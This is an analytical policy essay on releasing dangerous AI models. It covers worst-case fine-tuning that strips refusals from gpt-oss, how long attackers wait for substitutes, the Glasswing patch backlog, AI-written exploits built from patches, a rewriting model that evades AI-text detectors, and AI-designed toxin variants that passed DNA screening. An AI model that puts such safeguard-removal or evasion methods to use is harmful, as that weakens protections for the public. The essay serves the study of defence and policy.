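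OpenAI's 2025 study is the best-documented example. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. In biology, OpenAI removed the model's refusals and trained it to use a web browser. It also gave the model extra practice at spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, the task where the model was furthest behind human experts. In cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

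The company compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3, which it had rated below its High threshold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports these findings:

- On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others.
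- It was generally the best of the open models in biology, though on most tests another open model came close to the ordinary version of gpt-oss.
- On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.
- Retraining hardly improved its hacking, and o3 remained ahead. Neither could break into OpenAI's simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

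OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, because OpenAI did not retrain the other models to cause harm. But the comparison may have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. OpenAI used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and did not teach the model the weapons-related material it had filtered out of the training data. An attacker with a better dataset could also repeat the retraining years later.

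METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's test methods and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. But OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days and didn't ask METR whether to release the model. OpenAI also said it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but didn't tell METR what they were. Outsiders can see the model's scores but can't tell how close those scores came to stopping the release.

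#### Who has done it since

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model known to have had such tests before release.

According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned versions of its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026 because it did not regard refusals as a lasting safeguard. It also hired outside testers, including FAR.AI for weapons and cyberattacks. In some areas, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully add to the real-world risk from existing open models. In others, they found that the safeguards were not meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models, which is less reassuring because an attacker can strip the safeguards from all of these models.

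Comparing models as their developers released them is more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam's biology scores with those of 12 other open models and rates Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as limited. Such scores help estimate marginal risk, but a developer also needs to know what retraining would add.

Worst-case testing measures how dangerous a model is with its safeguards removed, but doesn't make the model safer. If the model adds little danger in that state, the developer can publish it, and any safeguards that survive provide extra protection. Better refusals won't help if the model is too dangerous without them, because people who download it can remove them.

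### When a bundle is a real option

Removable safeguards can still stop people who won't bother to remove them. In Commey's model of open release, safeguards deter opportunistic misuse but not sophisticated attackers. In the units used earlier, suppose casual users would cause 120 of the 150 units of harm, and the safeguards stop 90% of that harm. That leaves 12 units from casual users and 30 from skilled attackers, so *r* is 0.28 and the bundle scores 95 − 42 − 10 = 43. If skilled attackers would cause 120 of the 150 units instead, *r* is 0.82 and the score falls to −38.

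The first result may not last, because only one person has to remove the model's safeguards and share the modified copy. If casual users can find that copy, and the safeguards then prevent only half of the harm those users would cause, the score drops from 43 to −5. Someone who retrains a filtered model can share it too, so once one person has spent $80 to undo a safeguard, the next attacker pays almost nothing.

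Releasing a downloadable model with safeguards is therefore a real option in two situations. The first is when most of the likely harm comes from casual users, and copies with the safeguards removed are hard to find or run. The second is when the danger comes from specific knowledge that the developer can leave out without ruining the model, and that an attacker would struggle to obtain and teach to the model. Some details of weapons production might qualify. The developer would have to check by retraining the model on the missing material and letting it look things up, since an attacker could do both.

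Viral sequences in public databases don't meet the second condition, and neither does hacking ability that comes from general programming skill. For capabilities like these, safeguards published with the weights do little to stop determined attackers. The developer has to decide whether the model's benefits would outweigh its harms with the safeguards removed. If they wouldn't, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the capability as a hosted service.

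## How much time holding back buys, and who uses it

Keeping a model's weights private delays attackers only until someone else builds, steals or copies a model with the same abilities. The delay helps if attackers can't get those abilities elsewhere and defenders use the time to protect themselves.

### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this interval an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but attackers can't do it yet.

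Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and strengthening safeguards. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that someone would attempt them. But she argues that permanent restriction can't work because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability drops sharply once someone has reached it, even though the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land is a suspect.

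Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling how AI spreads gets harder as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses as well as bad ones. They urged governments and others to also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent. Better forecasts can make it start earlier, because people can begin preparing as soon as they know a capability is coming. She judged that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, since OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of providing such help.

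Many of the preparations she lists need no AI at all, such as stockpiling protective equipment, screening DNA orders and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. She also warns that the buffer could be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. She limits her argument to misuse by people because she is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

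### How far behind open models are

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is a rough guide to the length of the buffer. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) estimate this lag at about eight months, based on past trends. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's tests between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

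The institute's estimate compares test scores and release dates. Its tests included 70 narrow tasks and a few *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. The institute considers the evidence from the ranges weaker, although they resemble real attacks more closely. If the same lag applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners in April 2026, comparable open-weight models would have arrived between August and November. But rivals might take longer to match a model they can't use.

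An attacker also needs more than a model that matches a closed model's score. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so many people who can download it can't run it themselves. But some open models are very cheap to use. At advertised prices, one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. These prices leave out the attacker's labour and the cost of finding a way into a real target.

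Attackers can get a model's capabilities before an open release by stealing its weights or by *distillation*, which means training another model on its outputs. Ee and Kraprayoon call hostile distillation "profoundly difficult to stop". Limiting access to a few partners should make distillation harder, since it requires a large number of outputs, but it won't stop attackers from stealing the weights.

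Neither Commey nor Ee and Kraprayoon estimate how much theft and distillation shorten the buffer, but Commey gives a way to combine such routes. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding each month, independently of the others, their rates can be added. In an invented example, attackers would wait an average of six months for an open equivalent, 12 months for a distilled copy and 24 months for a theft. The combined rate is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 = 7/24 per month, so the average wait for whichever comes first is 24/7, or about 3.4 months, compared with six months if an open equivalent were the only route.

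### Whom withholding delays

Defenders have to wait for a substitute too. Commey's welfare model, which first appeared in July 2026, is a mathematical comparison of release policies that treats this as the central problem. It divides the people affected into three groups:

- *Sophisticated attackers*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can pursue a substitute while a developer withholds its model.
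- *Opportunistic attackers* mostly use whatever is easy to get.
- *Defenders* are spread across many organisations, and many have few resources.

A laboratory already has a dual-use model and can keep it behind controlled access, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with removable safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Commey scores each policy by its total welfare, *W*:

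*W* = ∫ e^(−*ρt*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

Here *b* is the benefit at each moment and *H* is the expected harm. The discount rate *ρ* makes later benefits and harms count for less, and *I* is a one-off loss, such as the loss from publishing weights that nobody can recall. Harm grows disproportionately as attackers' abilities move further ahead of defenders'. Opportunistic misuse adds to the harm separately.

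Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, *λ*. The probability that a group has one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*λt*), and the average wait is 1/*λ*. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of withholding, the attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders a 50% chance. Immediate release would have raised both chances to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

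The main result is that withholding gives more access over time to whichever group finds substitutes at a higher rate, sophisticated attackers or defenders. If a well-funded spy agency is likely to find a substitute sooner than a water company, holding back delays the water company more.

That doesn't make release the better choice. Opportunistic attackers have little chance of finding a substitute, so release gives them nearly the whole uplift. A capability may also be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. Release then adds slightly more to attackers' abilities than to defenders', even though withholding delays defenders more.

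#### Whether a head start works

The policy of serving defenders first resembles what Anthropic did with Glasswing, except that in Commey's version the laboratory eventually publishes the weights. It works only if defenders have protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey calculates the probability of this as

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × [1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)]

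where *μ* is the rate at which defenders put protections in place, *λ* is the attackers' rate and *τ* is the length of the head start. In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average. A six-month head start then succeeds about 60% of the time and a one-year head start about 70%. Even an unlimited one would succeed only 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

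If defenders instead take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start has an 11% chance of success, and extending it indefinitely would barely help. A developer in that position would do more good by helping defenders work faster.

#### What the model leaves out

Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, serving defenders first in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 32% of cases with a wider range and 8% with a narrower one.

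Commey makes several simplifications that matter in practice. One is that attackers and defenders search independently, but when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, both sides could download them on the same day. Others are that a substitute is either adequate or useless, that trusted partners never leak, and that repairs never fail. Most importantly, the rates are illustrative. Commey lists six quantities that someone would need to measure, including how long each group takes to get a usable substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Project Glasswing offers some evidence on the second of these.

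### What defenders did with Mythos

After a month of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners reported finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet services company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

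Some partners also repaired flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Mozilla made these fixes before releasing the new version. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Oracle moved its main security updates from quarterly to monthly.

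These are mostly Anthropic's accounts of its customers' results, and Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. It withheld most of the details to avoid helping attackers, which is the usual practice until users have had time to update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this secrecy and thought the data looked odd because maintainers had patched so few of the flaws.

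The figures for open-source software are better because Anthropic scans it directly and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, gives the May figures for reports and patches, and the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
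|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between these dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic's count of reports grew by about 650 a month. At that rate, maintainers would take nearly four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws still unpatched in November, even if Anthropic reported no more. The comparison is rough because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its count of reports, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The comparison also misses some patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

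By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said these flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which is hard to reconcile with how many remained unpatched. The average may cover only flaws already patched, and so understate the time by leaving out those still waiting for a fix.

#### How many of the flaws are real

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% as real. But most of the reports maintainers received hadn't gone through this review. Anthropic had sent 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything.

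Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 security reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he had analysed 34 by early November, of which 19 weren't security flaws and six were confirmed low-severity flaws. We can't infer the overall error rate from one project, but each false report took time that an unpaid or overworked maintainer could have spent on a repair.

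Severity is also in dispute. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. Garrity has a commercial interest because he works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he took the ratings from Anthropic's public ledger.

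He also found that the ledger and the dashboard give different counts of patched flaws. In September the dashboard showed 421 and the ledger 202. By November the dashboard count had risen to 629, but the ledger count only to 217. Anthropic's figures therefore support the conclusion that repair is slow, but not a precise estimate of how slow.

### Why finding flaws is the easy part

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck in cyber defence. Once a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, then write and test a patch, and the flaw stays dangerous until users install that patch. Mythos made finding flaws much faster but did not speed up the later steps nearly as much.

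Testing a patch is slow because an organisation has to check that it won't cause failures in its own systems. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to write patches. On 8 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings."

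The strain extends well beyond Glasswing. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, after averaging about 100 a month in 2025. Microsoft credits AI tools for the increase, and Hackaday sympathises with the administrators who must test and install the fixes. The figures are good evidence that a rich company can repair its own software quickly, but little evidence of how soon a hospital installs the repairs.

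Companies that own the code have a clear advantage over volunteers in patching it quickly. Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source maintainers are usually volunteers who work through a formal disclosure process. In this comparison, who did the repairs seems to have mattered more than access to the strongest model.

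#### Using the buffer well

Ee and Kraprayoon warn that a buffer can hide a problem without solving it. They compare it to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had been vaccinated and the vaccines were weaker. They want governments to fund a programme like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. It would have three parts:

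- *Triage* decides whom to help first, such as water and power companies, or the makers of software that many of them share.
- *Translation* turns a general AI model into a tool that a particular kind of organisation can use. An American government programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and one team is building simulated hospitals to test them in.
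- *Distribution* gets the tools to organisations that lack staff, for example by sending engineers to work alongside them.

Some of this work has begun. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks and prioritises flaws found with AI and passes them to government agencies and infrastructure operators. Commey notes that the announcement gave no repair times. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patched software.

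AI may also speed up repair. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, has started letting paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish checking them. That saves time but leaves customers to discover any mistakes. The same report describes an attack operation in which AI turns newly released patches into working attacks with no human involved, so waiting to install a patch is riskier than before.

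### A worked example

Withholding a model gives defenders time to repair the flaws it finds before attackers get an equivalent model. If the model finds 1,000 serious flaws, defenders repair 100 a month, and attackers get an equivalent after six months, defenders will have repaired 600 by then, and 400 will remain for attackers to find. The table shows how many remain with other repair rates and delays.

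| Repairs per month | Attackers equipped after 4 months | After 6 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 800 | 700 | 600 | 400 |
| 100 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 repairs a month and a four-month lag, 600 flaws remain when attackers catch up. Doubling either the repair rate or the lag reduces that to 200. Faster repair also helps after attackers catch up, because defenders fix the last 200 flaws in one month at the doubled rate instead of two.

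This difference can be measured in *flaw-months*. One flaw-month is one flaw left open for one month while attackers have the model. In the starting example, the remaining 400 flaws take four months to repair, and an average of 200 are open during that time, which makes 800 flaw-months. If the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day and repairs had continued at the same rate, the total would have been 5,000. The six-month head start therefore prevents 84% of the exposure.

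With immediate release, more people could use the model to find flaws faster and help repair them, but a sixfold increase in repairs seems unlikely when the same few maintainers have to approve the patches. Defenders would need that increase, to 625 repairs a month, to bring the total down to 800 flaw-months without a head start.

The example understates the danger in one respect, since it counts a flaw as repaired once a patch exists. If users take two months to install each patch, only 400 flaws are closed when attackers get the model, and the total rises from 800 flaw-months to 1,800. Cutting installation time from two months to one would then help as much as holding the model back for another month.

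#### Replacing the invented numbers

The open-source repair rate is close to the invented 100 a month, but it covers flaws of every severity. A proper estimate would need the rate for serious flaws alone and an agreed definition of "serious". If the difference in ratings that Garrity found held generally, maintainers would agree with Claude on only about 560 of 1,000 flaws it called serious. Defenders who could identify those 560 and repaired 100 of them a month would finish before attackers caught up.

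It would also need to estimate how many of the remaining flaws attackers would find and use. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, according to Hackaday. This suggests that most of the 400 leftover flaws would never cause harm. But the list reflects what was worth attacking when attacks still took skilled labour, and many more flaws could be worth using if attacks became easier. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have already seen several cases in which an outside researcher independently found a flaw that AI had found first, and attackers could do the same.

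The lag should be measured as the time until attackers can use an equivalent model by any route, including theft. The release dates of open models don't show when a model is stolen. To find out whether fixes have been installed, someone would have to survey the computers that run the affected software. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, even if nobody has installed it.

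## When the safeguard is itself hazardous

Releasing a fix can endanger people who haven't installed it, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong and then attack them. The harm that a safeguard itself adds is *K* in the earlier formula. A safeguard may be the same capability it protects against, such as a tool that finds software flaws. It may teach people about the danger, as a fix does. It may also lead people to take more risks, or give someone power over others.

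### Safeguards that are the same capability

Releasing an AI tool that finds software flaws can leave people worse off, even if the aim is to find the flaws before attackers do. Suppose attackers know of two flaws in a program, and a new tool that anyone can use finds 100. The company repairs 90 of them, including the two that attackers knew about. The program now has far fewer flaws, but attackers can use the tool to find the ten that were not repaired, five times as many as they knew about before.

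Defenders do better when they have information that attackers lack. A software company can show the model its source code, whereas an outsider attacking a closed product usually has only the compiled version, which is much harder to read. Open-source projects don't have this advantage. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), who tested Anthropic's models for the company, found some evidence that secrecy matters in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote working exploits for two flaws in the Firefox browser, which is open source, and none for Windows, which is closed. Mythos Preview wrote eight for each. Firefox and Windows differ in other ways too, but secrecy seems to have helped more against the weaker model than the stronger one.

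A developer can also try to release only the more defensive part of the ability. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1, which is allowed to look for flaws but not to write exploits. In the Firefox tests, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the 18 flaws but exploited only two, so a model that stopped after triggering them would have been much less useful to an unskilled attacker. A skilled attacker could still write the exploits by hand.

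#### Grover

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that a dangerous model was its own best safeguard. They introduced Grover, a model that could write a whole news article from a headline and a few other details. Raters hired online gave articles from propaganda websites 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and 2.42 after Grover rewrote them.

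The researchers then turned Grover into a detector by training it to label articles as human-written or machine-written. They trained each detector on 5,000 articles of each kind and tested it on 8,000 others, half of them human-written, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows how well several detectors recognised articles by the largest version of Grover.

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
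|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest version | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover, middle version | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT, a Google model that reads text but isn't designed to write it | 340 million | 68.0% |
| FastText, a simple word-counting classifier | 11 million | 63.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 73% for the best rival, slightly more than the 70.1% in its detailed results. Size explains part of Grover's lead. The largest version beat GPT-2 by 21.5 percentage points but had over four times as many parameters. At equal size, the lead was 9.4 points.

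Zellers and colleagues think Grover's remaining advantage as a detector comes from how it chooses words when generating text. At each step, the generator picks at random from its most likely words and ignores the rest, which might have a combined probability of 4%. A human writer sometimes uses one of those unlikely words. If people did so 4% of the time, a 100-word passage would have a 0.96^100, or about 1.7%, chance of containing none. A long text without such words is therefore suspicious, but a detector can use this clue only if it can identify the words the generator would have ignored, and another copy of Grover does that best.

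The researchers concluded that keeping generators private would leave people with "little recourse against adversarial attacks". In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers added that Grover couldn't do much damage, since propagandists would still need a lot of human labour to keep its articles on message. Training the largest version cost only about $35,000, so a serious propagandist could afford to build a bigger model. Zellers wanted research on defences to start before that happened.

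That last point also weakens the case for Grover as a safeguard. When the generator was larger than the Grover model used to detect it, accuracy fell below 81%. Grover therefore works worst against a propagandist with a bigger model, who is also the main reason to release it. The release still made sense as research, and it probably added little harm if anyone with $35,000 could reproduce the model.

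#### What later detectors showed

OpenAI's work on GPT-2 soon cast doubt on the claim that the best detector of generated text is the model that generated it. The detector that OpenAI published with the full model was based on RoBERTa, a language model that doesn't generate text. Solaiman and colleagues found that it consistently beat a detector of the same size based on GPT-2. They suggest that reading a passage in both directions can help a model detect generated text, though this design is less useful for writing. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), a survey of the field, points out that this contradicts the conclusion about Grover.

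OpenAI needed samples of GPT-2's writing to train the detector, and other researchers could use the same samples without having the model. In May 2019, six months before releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI published texts written by all four sizes of the model. This gave people who wanted to build detectors much of what they needed without giving propagandists any new ability to generate text.

Detectors also worked less well on text unlike their training examples. Zellers reported that Grover recognised GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy, but the 2020 survey cites later work in which Grover did poorly on text from other generators. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover was much worse at recognising GPT-2's text after they trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing. Grover still flagged a few of these texts and almost never flagged human ones, so even one or two flags in a hundred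 texts from an account could be a reason to suspect it.

By late 2026, the strongest general models were good at detecting AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that leading closed models match purpose-built detectors, far outperform open-weight models, and almost never mistake human writing for AI writing. Companies already sell access to these models, so offering detection through the same service adds no new ability to write fake news. The result doesn't establish whether a model has a special advantage in detecting its own text, because these models are better than older ones at most tasks.

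Evasion has improved too. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which translating, summarising or rewording ChatGPT's answers cut the accuracy of trained detectors by 12 to 13 points, although nobody designed those changes to fool them. Deliberate evasion works better. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) describes a rewriting model, trained by reinforcement learning, that reduced detection to 0.1% on average when detectors were set to flag 1% of human texts by mistake, so they would flag human texts at ten times the rate of rewritten machine texts.

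Detectors can also harm the people they misjudge. The same paper cites 2023 research in which detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays by non-native English speakers. A university that used such a detector to catch cheating would have accused many honest students, while students who paid for a good rewriting tool could have avoided detection.

### Safeguards that teach people about the danger

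#### From patch to exploit

When a software company releases a fix for a security flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then use it against people who haven't updated. Security researchers call such flaws *N-days*, because attackers exploit them some number of days after disclosure.

This analysis used to take skilled people a long time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took at least a month to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. Xiao and colleagues tested how much faster AI could do the analysis. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview produced its first "proof-of-concept exploit" for a Windows flaw within 31 minutes. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos could only trigger the flaw and crash the computer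 at that point, and the working exploits took longer. A crash shows that Mythos had found the flaw, but it doesn't give an attacker control.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| What Mythos got | The change to the source code | Compiled versions from before and after the fix, and Microsoft's public notice |
| First crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Flaws it could trigger | 14 | 18 |
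| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time to produce all eight | About 12 hours | About 18 hours |

The 18-hour figure comes from SecurityWeek. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total at Anthropic's prices, or about $2,000 each. Each one gave an ordinary user's account full control of the computer.

These results come from a company testing its own product, and they leave out much of a real attack. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the computer. The Firefox tests used only the part of the browser that runs web-page code. An attacker must also find targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. But Xiao and colleagues made the Firefox task harder in one respect. They removed the test that Mozilla had published with each fix, and those tests could have helped Mythos trigger the flaws.

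Even with these limits, the results matter because updates are slow. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating companies' computers, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of them and doesn't force a restart until day 11. That is fast enough if an attacker needs two months to write an exploit, but if it takes 18 hours, almost every computer is exposed for days.

Microsoft also rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, to help customers decide what to fix first. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely targets. Mythos triggered 13 of those 14 and wrote a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Microsoft based its ratings on what human attackers could do, so customers who rely on them might now delay the wrong fixes.

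Fixes are still worth releasing, because without them every user stays vulnerable to anyone who finds the flaw independently. But a fix has its own *K*, which is highest just after release and falls as people install it.

#### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous, usually by comparing the order with sequences from known toxins and pathogens. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) calls this stage a "key choke point" because it is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. The companies need a good list of what to block, but someone planning harm could use the same list to learn which sequences are dangerous, and could use a record of the screening software's mistakes to learn what it would let through.

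Researchers at Microsoft ran into this problem in 2023, when they tested whether AI could redesign a dangerous protein so that screening would miss it. AI protein design tools can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape, so the new sequence may no longer match anything on the screening list. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with the Nobel laureate David Baker, generated alternative versions of the toxin ricin. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed screening. When Horvitz's group brought a paper on this to a workshop in October 2023, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

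WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that in a larger study that followed, the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, which the screening tools didn't catch consistently. The researchers then worked with the tools' providers to improve the tools. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The team published the study in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the workshop.

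The result before the fix and the 97% come from different sets of sequences, so we can't tell from them exactly how much screening improved. All the designs were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would have worked as toxins. If the updated tools mostly miss designs that would make harmless proteins, the remaining gap is smaller than 3%, but if they miss the designs most likely to work, it could matter a great deal.

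The researchers withheld the sensitive data and code from the paper, and a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls access to them. IBBIS checks who each applicant is and why they want the material, and divides the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be, so a researcher can study the method without getting everything needed to test ways around the screening. Anyone can still learn from the paper that the weakness existed, and people with similar design tools could generate their own variants.

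Updated software also can't detect every danger that AI might design. One expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting which future synthetic proteins could be harmful would be a significant challenge. If researchers learn to predict this well enough to block harmful proteins, the same predictions could help someone design them.

### Safeguards that change behaviour or create power

#### Locks on nuclear weapons

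A safeguard can work as designed and still increase the total risk if people respond to it by doing something more dangerous. Nuclear weapons are the classic case. A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents people from arming a weapon without a code from a higher authority. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting these locks to weapons in Europe, where it feared that local commanders or allied forces might use them without permission.

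A lock makes each weapon safer, but it may also make a government more willing to spread weapons across many bases or keep them ready to fire. Suppose a lock halves the yearly chance that someone will use a given weapon without permission, and the government then deploys three times as many. The total risk rises by about half. The same could happen with AI if a company trusted its classifiers so much that it released a far more dangerous model than it otherwise would have.

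Sharing the locks with a rival can also be dangerous. A rival that controls its weapons better is less likely to start a war by accident, but the help may make its weapons easier to deploy or reveal details of how one's own weapons work. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States has helped some rivals with nuclear safety and refused others. He argues that the answer depends partly on how complex the technology is. Governments can share a simple idea by describing it, but more complex systems require experts from both sides to work together and pass on practical knowledge, which is hard to do without trust and without revealing secrets.

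The receiving country also has reasons for caution. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but didn't give it the coded locks. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A company in one country might have similar doubts about a safety monitor from a rival country's AI laboratory, since a program that can stop a model can also be used to sabotage it.

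Ding's distinction suggests that rival AI developers can most easily share safeguards they can describe in general terms, such as keeping a person in charge of certain decisions. A developer could explain that rule without revealing details of its model. A classifier that reads a model's internal activity is harder to share, because a developer might have to reveal how its model works to help someone else build one.

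#### Identity checks and logs

Companies that verify users' identities and log their activity also learn a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong. Solaiman and colleagues recommended such tracking in 2019, saying that platforms should look beyond the text of a post for signs of abuse, such as how quickly someone wrote it, how many accounts shared an IP address, and who was connected to whom.

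They expected this information to become more important as models improved, because a good enough model would write text that no detector could distinguish from a person's. If they are right, platforms will have to watch their users more closely as AI gets better at imitating people, in order to tell which accounts are genuine. A dissident who posts anonymously would then be in more danger from the safeguard than from the fake accounts it removes.

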